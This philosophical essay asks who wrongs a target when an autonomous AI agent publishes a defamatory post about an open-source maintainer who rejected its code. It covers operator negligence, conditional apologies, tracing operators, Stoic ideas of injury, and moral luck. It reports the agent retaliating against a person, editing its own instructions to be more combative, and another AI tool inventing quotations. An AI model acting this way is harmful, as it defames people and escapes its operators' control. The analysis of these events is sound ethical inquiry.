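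A parrot that swears at visitors is a useful comparison. If its owner taught it to swear at them, the owner is insulting them through the parrot. If it picked up the words from the television, nobody has insulted the first visitor. But an owner who hears the swearing and leaves the cage by the front door for another week can no longer say that it has nothing to do with them. Unlike a parrot, MJ Rathbun could research one man and write accusations that strangers might believe, so the post could damage his standing even if nobody had insulted him. But the point about the owner also applies to MJ Rathbun's operator, which makes the operator's conduct after the post appeared especially important.

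Only people seem able to wrong someone by imposing a risk. Marcus risked Leila's job when he let the agent publish unchecked. The agent arguably created a further risk when it wrote the accusation, but if it has no duties, Marcus is responsible for that risk too, just as someone who lets a dog off its lead in the park is responsible if it bites someone.

Several people may share that responsibility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) observes that accounts of responsibility usually describe people whose actions have direct, well-defined consequences, which a developer's decisions rarely have. The company that trained a model may know that the model sometimes writes vicious posts, but it cannot know whom they will be about. The company also has good reason to let the model write critically about real people, since journalists and reviewers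 do so every day. MJ Rathbun's operator switched between models from several companies so that none of the companies saw everything the agent was doing, which made it even harder for any developer to step in.

### Resentment and the objective attitude

The English philosopher P. F. Strawson offered another way to decide who can wrong us, by asking whom it makes sense to resent. *Who is responsible?* (2025) describes Strawson's essay "Freedom and Resentment" (1962) as one of the most influential in the debate about responsibility. Strawson noticed that if someone treads on your hand, it may hurt as much if it was an accident as if they did it out of contempt, but you resent the contempt far more. Resentment responds to how much regard people show us. He called it a reactive attitude, along with gratitude and indignation.

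We give up resentment in two kinds of cases. In the first, the person has an excuse, such as having slipped, and we still treat them as responsible in general. In the second, we stop seeing the person as a suitable target for resentment at all, as with a small child or someone experiencing severe psychosis. Strawson called this second response the objective attitude, in which we think about how to manage, treat or guard against the person and no longer argue with them or feel wronged by them.

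Shambaugh's response to MJ Rathbun was close to the objective attitude. He analysed its activity log, asked its operator to shut it down, and asked GitHub to keep the account visible as a public record, much as one would deal with a hazard. He may also have stayed calm partly because he knew that no unhinged person was behind the post, and not just because he is hard to upset. He might have minded much more if a colleague had written the same words. If so, his calm is weak evidence of whether the *operator* wronged him.

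Strawson's approach also has critics. As *Who is responsible?* reports, the philosopher Kate Manne argues that reactive attitudes, which are supposed to track moral wrongs, often follow differences in power and keep vulnerable groups in line. People can therefore resent someone who has done nothing wrong. Some of the online commenters who took the agent's side were presumably indignant with Shambaugh, but that doesn't show that he had wronged the agent or anyone else.

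### Whom do people blame?

*Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023) found that people differ in whether they blame an algorithm that causes harm. Some blame machines as much as they blame humans and companies. Others reject the idea of blaming a machine and do not blame it at all. A third group sees AI systems as subordinates of their developers and users, and blames them moderately. Véliz wrote that we do not feel moral outrage against algorithms and that it would not occur to us to punish one, which is too simple as a description of the public.

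People blamed the humans and companies involved according to how unfair and harmful the decision was, but their blame for the machine depended mostly on whether they thought blaming machines was appropriate at all. A study of this kind therefore measures people's general views of machines more than how badly a particular system behaved.

Véliz also worried that people who blame algorithms will excuse the humans responsible. But *Blaming Humans and Machines* found that those who blamed the AI system also blamed its developers more. This is partly reassuring, though an operator who stays anonymous can escape the consequences no matter how much people blame them.

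An earlier study, *Guilty Artificial Minds* (2021), examined people's blame of AI systems alongside their blame of corporations, which they already treat as able to act, intend and deserve blame. It warned that such findings cannot settle whether machines really are proper objects of blame, since the public may be mistaken, and this limit applies to all of this research.

For *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior*, Banks (2025) interviewed 28 people who were not AI experts. Only six said anything negative when explaining what language models are and how they work, and 14 mentioned bad behaviour when asked what they thought of the technology overall. They had much more to say about seven invented conversations that each showed an AI system violating a moral norm. In one, a user who has had a rough day asks for encouragement, and the system suggests that people may find the user exhausting to be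 around.

Across the seven conversations, the complaints were that the system had failed to do its job and that it had behaved in a socially jarring way. One might make the first complaint about a broken appliance and the second about a rude person, so these interviewees did not separate the two as neatly as philosophers do. The sample was small and included few conservatives, and the conversations involved chatbots, not agents acting on strangers. The interviews suggest how people think about bad behaviour by AI, but they don't show how common each view is.

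### What the operator did

If the agent had no duties, Shambaugh's complaint has to be against a person, most obviously the operator. In the scenario Shambaugh thought most likely, the operator did not order or approve the post, so the complaint would be one of negligence, a failure to take the care that one owes to other people. A person can be negligent without being hostile. Nomy Arpaly, a philosopher whom Véliz quotes, distinguishes ill will from a mere deficiency of good will, which includes being oblivious or indifferent to things that matter morally. People can reasonably resent indifference as well as ill will.

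Most of the evidence comes from the operator's statement, which The Shamblog reproduces. When the agent reported a comment or a mention, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The agent's personality file contained instructions not to let humans or AI "bully or intimidate" it and to push back when necessary. The file's one firm rule was not to be an asshole or leak private information, and everything else was "fair game". The agent could edit the file, and the operator did not know when two of the more combative lines had appeared.

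The operator told the agent to blog often about its work so that they could read the blog instead of getting messages. They therefore supervised the agent by reading what it had already published. The public could read anything it wrote about a real person at least as soon as the operator, the only person who could have stopped it. The operator could have asked to see any post that named someone before it went up, which would have taken a few minutes a day.

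The operator ran the agent on an isolated virtual machine with separate accounts, which protected their own personal data. This shows that they had thought about what the agent might do to them, though it is ordinary good practice and does not prove that they expected trouble. The statement describes no comparable safeguard for strangers.

The operator has some defence for the period before the post appeared. Nobody had documented an attack quite like this, the personality file was tame, and the operator could say that they relied on the safety training of the models they used. One commenter on The Shamblog compared the operator to someone who leaves a gun where a monkey can find it and then says the shooting was not their fault. The comparison is a little unfair, because everyone knows what guns do, while the operator had set up a program to fix bugs.

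The defence is much weaker for the days that followed. By the operator's account, the agent linked to its post and later told them about the negative reaction, and their only response was the remark about acting more professionally. They kept the agent running for six days after the attack was published and have not explained why. Shambaugh guessed that they were too interested in their social experiment to shut it down. Whatever the reason, they had by then been warned about a specific person and could have taken the page down. By leaving the post up, they made the insult partly their own, as the parrot's owner did.

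Suppose instead that an operator had checked every post about a named person, and the agent had got round the check in a way nobody could have foreseen. Some writers would call the result a responsibility gap, which AI Futures' *AI and Moral Responsibility* defines as a situation where nobody can be held to account. If the agent has no duties and every person took proper care, the target has suffered a misfortune, like someone hit by a healthy tree that falls. List suggests that regulators should allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if the systems work as moral agents or someone has agreed to accept liability for them. The target could then collect compensation from whoever had accepted liability, even though that party had done nothing wrong.

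### An apology with a condition

The operator made a conditional apology, which The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* quotes as "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you, I apologize." The operator also told the agent that "we had good intentions, but things just didn't work out".

A conditional apology can be honest when the person apologizing doesn't know whether there is anything to be sorry for. A driver who may have scraped a parked car, for example, might leave a note that says "sorry if I scratched it". But the operator knew that their agent had published the post and that they had not read it first. They were uncertain only about its effect on Shambaugh.

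The condition also puts a resilient target in an awkward position. Shambaugh had said publicly that he could handle a blog post. If he now said that the attack had not harmed him personally, the apology would no longer apply, so to keep it he would have to present himself as more injured than he felt. A more sensitive maintainer would receive a full apology for the same conduct.

Whether an apology is owed without harm depends on whether there can be a wrong without harm. Someone who accepts the injury hypothesis will think the operator was right to make the apology conditional on harm. Even then, the condition was probably met, since the attack took up Shambaugh's time and did some damage to his reputation. On Kumar's view, the operator owed an apology whether or not Shambaugh was harmed, because they failed to treat him as he was entitled to expect. The operator could have written, without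 an "if", that they let software publish accusations about him that they hadn't read, and that they should not have done so.

van der Rijt and colleagues add that an insincere apology can itself be an insult, because it tries to placate or manage a person who is owed real recognition. It is impossible to tell from outside how sincere the operator was, but anonymity did not help. Shambaugh could not ask them questions in their own name or see whether they changed their ways. The agent's apology raises a different problem. If van der Rijt and colleagues are right, a model that writes "I'm sorry" cannot thereby be sorry, so the apology gave Shambaugh no recognition at all. It might have corrected the record for readers who came across it, but a retraction on the original page would have done that better.

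### Finding the operator

Shambaugh learned what little he knows about the operator because the operator chose to come forward. He later found a few clues to the person's location and background but did not share them because he did not want to start a witch hunt. Most targets of an agent would have even less information about its operator.

Chocron and colleagues explain why it is hard to trace an agent's actions to the people behind it. The target can see what the agent does, but not which company's model it runs on or whose account pays for it. The company that hosts the model logs every call and the account that made it, but cannot see what the agent then does in the outside world. When the OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face, each company investigated its own half of the events, and the source became clear only once the two investigations connected. Human attackers are hard to trace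 for similar reasons, but agents work faster and can do damage that no human intended.

As a remedy, Chocron and colleagues propose planting a marker, which they call a canary, in something the agent will read, such as an odd reference code in a support message. An authorised body, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, then asks the model's host to search a short stretch of its logs for the code and identify the account. In their tests, this worked almost perfectly when the operator was not trying to hide. A determined operator could filter out strange codes, so the researchers also designed markers from features the agent needs for its task, such as a particular combination of topic and tone in a phone call.

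MJ Rathbun would have been fairly easy to trace this way, because it checked GitHub for mentions of itself and somebody could have put a code in a comment. But its operator rotated between several companies' models, so the request might have had to go to all of them. The method also works only while the agent is running, so shutting it down at once would have protected other people but prevented the trace. It also cannot identify operators who run a model entirely on their own hardware.

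A successful search would also leave open who wronged the target, because it identifies only an account. The account's holder might be a careless hobbyist, a harasser, or someone whose agent followed instructions that a stranger hid in a web page. One would still have to find out what the holder told the agent to do and what they did after learning what had happened.

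## Is the wrong smaller when the target is resilient?

Finding the operator and learning what they did doesn't tell a target how serious the wrong was. In one hypothetical case, Karl runs an AI agent that offers code to open-source projects, and he never checks what it publishes. Two maintainers, Ruth and Ivan, reject its code. The agent publishes a page about each of them, falsely saying that they take bribes to favour certain contributors. The pages are identical except for the names, and about the same number of people read and believe each one. Ruth reads hers and isn't upset. Ivan barely sleeps for a month and gives up his project. Karl has clearly hurt Ivan more, but it is less clear that he has *wronged* Ivan more, or that Ruth's calm should count in Karl's favour.

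### The Stoics on injury and insult

The Stoics, a school of philosophers in ancient Greece and Rome, took an extreme view of people like Ruth. Seneca, in *On the Firmness of the Wise Person*, told his friend Serenus that a wise person can receive neither injury nor insult. His model was the Roman statesman Cato, whom a mob had hustled through the streets, spitting at him and tearing off his toga. Seneca didn't mean that nobody attacks the wise. By "invulnerable" he meant never wounded, which is different from never struck. His main argument has four steps:

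1. To receive an injury is to suffer something bad.
2. The only thing that is truly bad for a person is moral baseness.
3. A wise person is full of virtue, which leaves no room for baseness.
4. Therefore, a wise person cannot receive an injury.

Few people now accept step 2, and Seneca's own example shows why. When King Demetrius captured Megara, soldiers looted the philosopher Stilbo's estate and assaulted his daughters. Demetrius asked Stilbo whether he had lost anything, and Stilbo said no, because he carried all his property with him. Seneca admired the answer, but most readers would think that Stilbo had lost a great deal and that his daughters had lost more. Seneca held that a wise person can't be harmed because such a person has a stake only in virtue. Ruth also has a stake in her reputation, so his argument doesn't apply to her.

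Seneca granted that a beating is unpleasant and that a wise person feels the death of a friend, so he allowed for pain without injury. But he also argued that nobody is injured without being disturbed, which would mean that a calm person is never injured. Nagel's example of a betrayed man who suffers a misfortune without feeling pain is a good reason to doubt that.

The distinction between doing an injury and receiving one is the most useful part of the essay for judging Karl. Seneca thought that someone could do an injury that nobody receives. A poisoner is a criminal even if the food weakens the poison, and a robber is still a robber if his sword catches in the victim's clothes. A thief who moves something from a person's country house to the same person's town house has committed theft, although the owner has lost nothing. On this view, the target's strength does not excuse the attacker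 at all.

It is less clear whether Seneca thought the target had a complaint. His wise man sometimes punishes people who insult him, but only to correct them, as he would children. He does it because they have done an injury, not because he has received one. When somebody struck Cato in the face, Cato neither took revenge nor forgave the man, but ignored the blow, which Seneca thought nobler than forgiving it. Someone who thinks people can be wronged without being harmed would say that Cato had a complaint and chose not to press it. That seems more accurate than saying he had no complaint, which would mean that the man owed Cato no apology but would have owed one to an easily offended senator for the same blow.

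The Stoic Epictetus argued in *The Handbook* that an insult lies in the target's own judgement. When someone provokes you, "it is your own opinion which provokes you", so you should gain time before you react. He also recommended meeting abusive language with patience until this becomes a habit. This is sensible advice for Ruth but a poor defence for Karl, because she can control only her own opinion of the page, not what strangers think after reading that she takes bribes.

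### Does the outcome decide how bad the wrong is?

Philosophers call cases like Ruth's and Ivan's cases of moral luck, where how much blame people deserve seems to depend on things they could not control. In *Dilemmas, Luck, and the Two Faces of Morality*, Frick adapts an example from Nagel. Lara and Ursula drive home equally drunk, each with a 2% chance of killing someone. Lara gets home safely, but Ursula runs over a child.

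Some philosophers hold that Lara and Ursula are equally blameworthy. In Susan Wolf's version, "equal fault deserves equal blame". Judith Jarvis Thomson thought that blame depends on how strong a reason someone's conduct gives us to think they are a bad person, and the two drivers give us the same reason. These views rest on what Nagel called the Control Principle, that we cannot morally assess people for what was not under their control. By this standard, Karl treated Ruth as badly as he treated Ivan, because he was equally careless towards both and had no control over which of them would lose sleep.

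What Karl could foresee does matter, because if he had known that Ivan was recovering from a breakdown, letting the agent target him would have been worse from the start. But operators seldom know such things about strangers, and it is hard to predict what will hurt even people they know. Seneca describes a Roman, Fidus Cornelius, who kept his composure when people attacked his character but wept in the Senate house when someone called him a plucked ostrich. An agent that writes about hundreds of people will probably reach some who are fragile. Its operator should take as much care as those people need, and can't claim credit afterwards if a particular target turns out to be resilient.

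Frick thinks the outcome greatly affects how seriously someone was *wronged*, whatever we decide about blame. Ursula violated the child's right not to be physically harmed, while Lara violated no such right, although she arguably wronged people along her route in a lesser way by putting them at risk. Frick adds a third driver, Rita, who is so drunk that she has a 40% chance of killing someone but also gets home safely. Rita behaved worse than Ursula, yet it would be strange to say that the parents of a child Rita endangered have more to resent than the parents of the child Ursula killed. Strawson also thought that resentment generally depends on both the size of the injury and the attitude behind it.

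Frick's solution is to separate how badly someone behaved from how seriously they wronged each person they affected. Karl was equally at fault towards Ruth and Ivan, but on this account he probably wronged Ivan more, because Ivan lost a month's sleep and a project through Karl's carelessness.

This is a plausible account of the difference, but it makes the wrong done to Ruth smaller by less than one might expect. The agent published a false page about her and people believed it, so she isn't like the pedestrians whom Lara happened to miss. In Seneca's terms, the page struck her without wounding her. Frick's drivers also differ in whether they killed a child, and hardly anyone doubts that children have a right not to be killed. A general right not to be upset is much more doubtful, since fair criticism upsets people too.

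If they have no such right, Ivan's distress makes the same wrong more costly, but it isn't a second wrong. Karl owes both maintainers a retraction and an apology, and he owes Ivan more compensation. (Courts have a rule about unusually fragile victims, the thin-skull rule, which makes a wrongdoer pay for the full injury.)

### Why might a target feel nothing?

Ruth could have been calm for several reasons, and they do not all affect the wrong in the same way.

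She might have been calm because she had not yet seen the page. Not knowing about it would spare her distress, but it would also prevent her from answering the accusation, so she would be less able to protect her reputation.

She might have the strength of character that the Stoics wanted to develop, in which case she deserves credit for it. If her self-control reduced what Karl owed her, then learning to keep her temper would have weakened her claim against anyone who later attacked her.

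The target might have prepared by keeping records of her decisions and warning colleagues that an agent might attack her. Seneca thought that people bear everything more easily when they are ready for it. But preparation doesn't make the attack less wrong, just as a strong lock may limit what a burglar takes but doesn't make it less wrong to break in.

She might also be so used to abuse that one more page doesn't upset her. This is the most troubling reason for her calm, because earlier mistreatment may have caused it.

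Finally, she might believe that a machine's insult does not count. Seneca made a similar argument about children. He traced *contumelia*, the Latin word for an insult, to the word for contempt, and said that an infant isn't capable of contempt, so it doesn't insult its mother when it spits on her. If AI agents aren't capable of contempt either, and no person meant the words, then Ruth may be right that nobody has insulted her. Unlike the other reasons, this one could make the wrong smaller. But it removes only the contempt, and a future employer could still find the false accusation of bribery. It also depends on Ruth being right about who wrote the page, because if Karl had dictated it, he would have insulted her.

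None of these reasons amounts to consent. People consent to particular treatment, while calm is only a reaction to it, and either can occur without the other. A boxer who agrees to be punched may still find it very painful, and a passer-by may barely notice a shove they never agreed to.

On Frick's test, someone who infringes your right wrongs you if you could permissibly and rationally have refused to let them. He borrows a case from Feinberg, in which a hiker caught in a blizzard breaks into an empty cabin and burns the furniture to stay alive. The hiker owes the owner compensation but has not wronged him, because the owner could not permissibly have refused. But if the owner's telephone number is on a note in the cabin and the hiker can call, Frick thinks the hiker may wrong the owner by not asking. Ruth could have refused to let Karl's agent publish lies about her, however little she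 minded them, and Karl never asked.

### Getting used to mistreatment

Philosophers call preferences adaptive when people have adjusted what they want to a bad situation they cannot easily change. Jon Elster compared this to the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides they are sour. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen warned that very deprived people often learn to expect little, so their deprivation can look small if we only ask them how satisfied they are.

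Seneca's essay contains a possible Roman example. Vatinius was a widely hated politician who joked so often about his own feet and short neck that he escaped the mockery of his enemies, including Cicero. Constant abuse had made him forget how to blush. Seneca concluded that if Vatinius could manage this through sheer brazenness, an educated person should be able to do it too. But the abuse may also have changed what Vatinius could feel, in which case his calm was part of the damage. An imagined objector in the same essay says that patience is very common and that people learn it through "long endurance of wrong itself".

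Self-reports of distress can therefore understate an injury. Suppose Ruth has received abuse almost every week for ten years. When her project asks its maintainers to rate from 0 to 10 how much agents' posts upset them, she answers 1. A newcomer who has received one mild post answers 8. If the project treated these ratings as a measure of injury, it would do the least for the person who had suffered the most abuse. Karl would also benefit from what earlier abusers had done to Ruth.

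However, it would be presumptuous to tell Ruth that her calm must be a symptom. People get used to many things harmlessly, such as cold water, and a single rating can't show whether that is what happened to her. It may help to ask whether she would stop the posts if doing so had no downside for her. Someone resigned to abuse may say yes immediately, while few winter swimmers would want warmer water. The answer could still mislead, because a person may have come to think of abuse as a normal part of the job. Whatever Ruth answers, Karl has a duty not to publish false accusations about her.

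### What it cost Shambaugh to stay calm

Some people stay calm only because they have done a lot of work to prepare. In his third post on The Shamblog, Shambaugh called himself "a uniquely well-prepared first target". When the attack appeared, he had already recognised the author as an AI agent. He had experimented with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, on his own computer and had followed the spread of OpenClaw. He had also been careful about what he posted under his real name, removed his personal information from data broker websites and frozen his credit reports.

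Shambaugh then spent hours that same day drafting a reply, hoping to get his own account out before the false one could spread. Later, a reporter at the technology site Ars Technica published quotations attributed to Shambaugh that an AI tool had invented, and the site retracted the article. Shambaugh asked the site to restore the text and state exactly why it had retracted it, so that people would not think the facts of the wider story were wrong, a misunderstanding he said had already occurred.

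The attack took up the hours he spent on the reply. Losing those hours set back his interests even though he was not upset, and a measure that recorded only distress would leave them out. The time he spent freezing his credit reports and learning about agents was not a loss caused by the attack, because he had done both beforehand and would have benefited from them anyway.

The work a target does to avoid being hurt also matters if the seriousness of a wrong depends on its outcome, because that work is part of the outcome. Few people could have done the same work. Shambaugh wrote that he had the time and expertise to respond, but that "the next thousand people won't be ready". One reader commented under the post that they would have been extremely stressed and terrified in his place.

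### Do people mind less when a machine does it?

Shambaugh was calm partly because he knew he was dealing with software. In several experiments, onlookers also reacted more mildly to software than to humans, although the experiments were about discrimination rather than personal attacks. Bigman, Wilson and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, had about 800 Americans read about a technology company that hired almost no women as software engineers. Some read that an algorithm had given female applicants lower ratings, and the others that a human-resources specialist had. Participants' ratings of their own anger, outrage and disgust at the discrimination averaged 61 out of 100 for the algorithm and 73 for the human. People saw less prejudice in the algorithm, and once the researchers took this into account, the difference in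 outrage disappeared.

The researchers had started with 240 participants and found no statistically significant difference, so they recruited more. Adding people after a nearly significant result makes a chance finding more likely. But they registered the extension publicly, and five further studies found the same pattern. The largest of these, with about 1,500 people in the UK, found the smallest effect. Even in the main study, a score of 61 out of 100 is far from indifference.

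Later research in China supports the finding. *Moral deficiency in AI decision-making* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared reactions to AI and human decisions that discriminated by education, age or gender. In the education case, the average moral response was 4.14 for AI and 5.05 for a human, and the gaps for age and gender were as large or nearly as large. Hu and colleagues attribute the difference to people's belief that AI is less capable than humans of intention and feeling.

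*People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans* (Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson, 2022) reported the opposite result about motives. In its four studies with 1,252 people, participants thought sexism had motivated an algorithm more than a human who did the same thing. The direction of the effect may depend on details of the case.

People who are less angry at a machine may still blame the organisation that uses it. *Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision* (Alon-Barkat, Busuioc and colleagues, 2025) reports a Dutch experiment in which 2,483 participants held public bodies just as responsible for discrimination by an algorithm as by a human. They held a body more responsible when it had developed the algorithm itself than when an outside supplier had. If the same is true of individuals, the public may blame an operator like Karl less because somebody else built his agent.

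*When AI is sexist* (Akay, Kanero and Bagci, 2026) found that people in Türkiye and the United States thought discrimination against women was less threatening when AI was responsible. They were no less willing to take collective action for women's equal treatment, such as signing a petition. But this doesn't show that they took both kinds of discrimination equally seriously, because people who had read an unrelated article were about as willing to act.

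Like the studies of blame, these experiments can't show how serious the wrong is. In the story Bigman and colleagues used, the women lost the same chance of a job whether an algorithm or a human rated them. If the seriousness of a wrong depends on what happened to the victim, people have no good reason to think the algorithm's discrimination wronged the women less. If it depends on the attitude behind the act, a milder reaction may be partly justified, because the algorithm presumably doesn't dislike women. But the people who built or used it may have been careless.

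This makes it hard to excuse Karl both because Ruth was calm and because a machine wrote the page. Her calm makes the wrong smaller only if outcomes matter, and the machine's lack of contempt does so only if attitudes matter. But if both matter, both also count against Karl, because his agent led strangers to believe a false accusation against Ruth, and he cared too little about the people it wrote about to read what it published.

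## Who else can be hurt when the target is not?

Ruth shrugged off the page that falsely accused her of taking bribes, but it could still hurt other people. A student who believed it might decide not to ask her for mentoring. Dana, who runs the project with her, might lose a grant because a foundation read that the project was corrupt. A maintainer of other software might see the page and start accepting agents' code to avoid the same treatment, and its users would then depend on code that nobody had checked properly.

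The attack on Shambaugh shows some of these effects in practice, although much of the evidence about them comes from Shambaugh himself.

### Readers who took the agent's side

The story spread quickly. On 19 February 2026, eight days after the attack, security expert Bruce Schneier's blog post *Malicious AI* linked to a Wall Street Journal article about the attack.

In his second post on The Shamblog, Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the comments he had seen sided with the agent. He noticed that this generally happened where someone had linked directly to the agent's blog, and less where people had read his own account or the full GitHub discussion. He did not think these commenters were foolish, because the attack was well written and emotionally compelling, and checking every claim people read online would take an impossible amount of work.

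If Shambaugh was right about the pattern, it mattered a lot which page people saw first. But he was judging from the comments he came across, and he was the person under attack. People who comment may also differ from those who only read, and some commenters are AI agents. One long comment supporting him under the same post is signed by an OpenClaw agent called Ember.

A reader could also side with the agent without being misled by it. Another commenter argued that Shambaugh could have avoided the drama by rejecting the code for its performance problems rather than for who submitted it. One can reasonably hold that opinion without believing anything false. The post misled only readers who believed its invented details or its guesses about Shambaugh's motives, and his estimate doesn't separate them from people who just disliked matplotlib's rule.

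### The invented quotations

Shambaugh had worried that an AI system might find the attack and repeat it to an employer. The day after his first post, a different kind of AI error led Ars Technica to attribute invented quotations to him. One was a warning that it would become harder to tell human intent from machine output.

According to 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*, the reporter responsible, Benj Edwards, said he was ill and rushing to finish when he accidentally used ChatGPT's paraphrase of the blog in place of Shambaugh's words. Shambaugh suspected that the chatbot may have made up plausible quotations because it could not open his website, which blocks AI tools.

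Ken Fisher, Ars Technica's editor-in-chief, later apologised to readers and to Shambaugh, and said a review of recent work had found no other problems. Kyle Orland, the article's second author, had his name on a retracted story, though he said he had always followed the site's rule on AI material to the best of his knowledge.

The invented quotations are good evidence that AI tools can add new errors to a story about a real person, even at a publication with a written policy against using them this way. The quotations did not repeat the agent's accusations, and if anything they made Shambaugh sound thoughtful, so they are not evidence that chatbots pass on accusations like MJ Rathbun's. But the block on Shambaugh's website suggests one way that could happen. If an AI tool can open an attack but not the target's reply, anyone who asks it about the target may hear only one side.

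### Witnesses who hold back

Maintainers are especially likely to notice an attack on another maintainer, and they may wonder how they would have coped. People who expect similar treatment may stop speaking or taking part, which is often called a chilling effect.

In January 2017, Pew Research Center surveyed 4,248 American adults about online harassment in general, according to The Washington Times (2017). It found that 66% had seen someone else harassed online. Of all the adults surveyed, 27% said that seeing harassment had led them not to post something, and 13% had stopped using an online service. About four in ten of those who had seen harassment had therefore held back from posting. Among women aged 18 to 29, 45% had held back. About 8% of adults had felt very anxious because they might be next.

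These figures rely on people's own explanations of why they kept quiet. Some of the silence may have been no great loss, for example if a person stayed out of an argument that had turned nasty. Some witnesses also became more active, with 17% of adults saying they had offered support to someone they thought was being harassed.

Experiments can show more directly what causes these reactions. *The Sussex Hate Crime Project* (Paterson, Walters and colleagues, 2018) reports on 20 studies, 13 of them experiments, with more than 4,000 people, most of whom were Muslim or lesbian, gay, bisexual or trans (LGBT). In one experiment, participants read an article about a vandal who had either acted out of hatred for their group or chosen the victim at random. Reading about the hateful vandal made participants feel that their group was under greater threat and feel more empathy for the victim. Those who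 felt more threatened tended to be angrier and more anxious.

Two smaller experiments, with 70 Muslim and 68 LGBT participants, tested reactions to online abuse. Material that attacked the participants' own group made them angrier and more likely to take action than similarly unpleasant material about something else.

People may not act on these feelings for long. In another of the Sussex studies, 774 LGBT people read about a homophobic attack and said how they expected to respond. When the researchers contacted them again three months later, their behaviour had changed little on average. Those who had said they would join community groups or raise awareness generally did so, but those who had said they would avoid certain places or improve their security were less likely to follow through. So a single news story may frighten people without making them withdraw permanently.

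It is unclear how far these results apply to open-source maintainers, who are not a persecuted minority. The agent attacked Shambaugh for applying a rule that his colleagues also had to apply, so they had more reason to worry than if it had insulted him at random. Maintainers can also stop volunteering, or accept an agent's code, much more easily than people can change their religion or sexuality. Maintainers might therefore withdraw more readily than the people in the Sussex studies, even if the attack frightened them less.

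None of the 13 Sussex experiments varied how upset the victim was, so they cannot show whether a calm target reassures witnesses. Shambaugh's readers may have concluded from his example that a person can get through such an attack, but they may equally have noticed how much time and expertise he needed.

### The next targets

If Ruth ignores the page, Karl may never find out what his agent did, and the agent may attack someone else. A resilient target who stays silent can therefore leave later targets in more danger than a distressed one who complains. Shambaugh avoided this problem by writing about the attack, which warned other people and put pressure on the operator. But publicity also brings the accusation to people who would never have seen it, as one hostile commenter told him.

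Other people's agents may behave similarly. In his first post on The Shamblog, Shambaugh wrote that the software behind such agents was already on hundreds of thousands of personal computers and that no central authority could shut the agents down. OpenClaw agents start with a default personality file, which contains instructions to "have opinions" and to be resourceful before asking for help. But operators can change the file and choose different models, so one agent's attack doesn't show that others would do the same.

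Shambaugh's warning that the next thousand people won't be ready and his claim that one person with a hundred agents could affect thousands of people were both predictions. In November 2026, nine months after the attack, J. Nathan Matias, who studies online communities, was still asking on social media for examples of AI agents used for harassment and whether anyone was collecting them. He expected both deliberate and unintentional harassment to become more common (Matias, 2026). But the evidence is still very thin. The Shambaugh case is one incident, and the Pew survey and the Sussex studies predate agents of this kind, so none of them shows how often agents attack people or how many witnesses withdraw as a result.

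### Are these people wronged too?

Ruth's student, Dana and the frightened maintainer could all suffer setbacks because of the page. That doesn't settle whether Karl has *wronged* them, which would give each of them a complaint of their own.

Later targets clearly have a complaint, since Karl owes them the same care that he owed Ruth. The student's complaint is fairly simple too, because the page was public and misleading readers was an obvious danger of publishing it unchecked. If Ruth had agreed to the page as a joke, she could have given up only her own complaint, and the student could still complain about being misled.

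Dana's complaint is harder to explain, because the page did not name her and she never believed it. The same difficulty arises when a victim's relatives complain. In *Wrongs to Us*, Schaus (2023) observes that the victim's spouse also sues in a huge number of American injury cases, and finds the reason both obvious and "deeply puzzling".

The legal philosopher Nicolas Cornell offers an explanation in *Wrongs, Rights, and Third Parties* (2015), where he argues that a person can be wronged even when no one has violated their rights. This conflicts with the usual definition of wronging someone as breaching a duty owed to them, because if you owe me a duty, I have a right that you perform it. In *Wrongs and Rights Come Apart, by Nicolas Cornell*, a review of Cornell's later book, Molina lists Darwall, Ripstein and Owens among the philosophers Cornell counts as opponents.

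One of Cornell's main examples, which Jonker (2023), in *Rights, Abstraction, and Correlativity*, quotes in full, is about a lie. You overhear a co-worker telling a customer that the South Bridge has reopened. Later that day you have an asthma attack, drive to the hospital by that route and find the bridge closed. It turns out that your co-worker disliked the customer and was playing a prank. Cornell's argument about this case runs roughly as follows:

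1. A right lets its holder demand something in advance, or waive it, and it guides the person who has the duty.
2. If you had a right that your co-worker not tell this lie, so did everyone else who might have overheard it.
3. With so many holders, the right could do neither job. Some listeners might enjoy the prank and waive their rights while others objected, and the co-worker could not know whose wishes to follow.
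4. So you had no such right.
5. But you can reasonably resent what your co-worker did and expect an apology, which is how people respond when someone has wronged them.
6. Therefore, your co-worker wronged you without violating any right of yours.

Cornell thinks you have a complaint if an act was wrong and injured you. As Jonker explains, he also thinks the act must have violated somebody's right, though not necessarily yours. On his view, Dana's complaint therefore depends partly on whether the page violated Ruth's rights. If it did, Dana can complain about losing the grant, however calmly Ruth took it. If the agent had instead published fair and accurate criticism that led the foundation to withdraw, Dana would have lost the same money but would have no complaint. So anyone who says that nobody wronged Ruth because she wasn't upset may also be dismissing Dana's complaint.

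### Where does the chain end?

The main objection is that Cornell's view gives far too many people a complaint. The legal philosopher Scott Hershovitz, reviewing the article for Jotwell, imagines a physical therapist who breaches confidentiality by telling one patient that another was sexually abused by her father. The patient who hears this starts thinking about abuse and later falsely accuses her own father. While he is driving carefully to meet his lawyer, a child runs into the road and he hits her. The father and the child both suffered because of the therapist's wrongful act, so Cornell's view would give both a complaint. But Hershovitz doubts that the breach wronged the father and thinks it would be unfair to blame the therapist for what happened to the child.

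The Ars Technica article raises the same problem. Suppose MJ Rathbun's operator was negligent. Without that negligence, there might have been no attack, no article about it and no invented quotations, and Orland's name might not have been on a retracted story. But it would be very odd to say that the operator wronged Orland and owes him an apology.

Slavny (2025), in *Relational Fault and Unforeseeable Victims*, tries to keep what is plausible in Cornell's view without letting the chain extend indefinitely. In his example, Ali sets off an explosion in a quarry without fencing it off, although he knows hikers often pass through. The hikers escape, but the explosion injures a paraglider whom an unforeseeable storm has blown into the quarry from miles away. Slavny thinks Ali wronged her, even though he was careless only towards the hikers. It would be strange for Ali to tell her he felt no guilt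 towards her because he had endangered somebody else.

Slavny considers two limits on such complaints. One is that the harm must not happen in too freakish a way, such as through a chain of unforeseeable collapses that ends in a landslide a mile away. A narrower version of his view adds that the harm must be similar enough to whatever made the act wrong. The harm to the paraglider meets this condition, because the danger of an explosion was the reason for the fence. Slavny admits that it is hard to say exactly what counts as similar enough.

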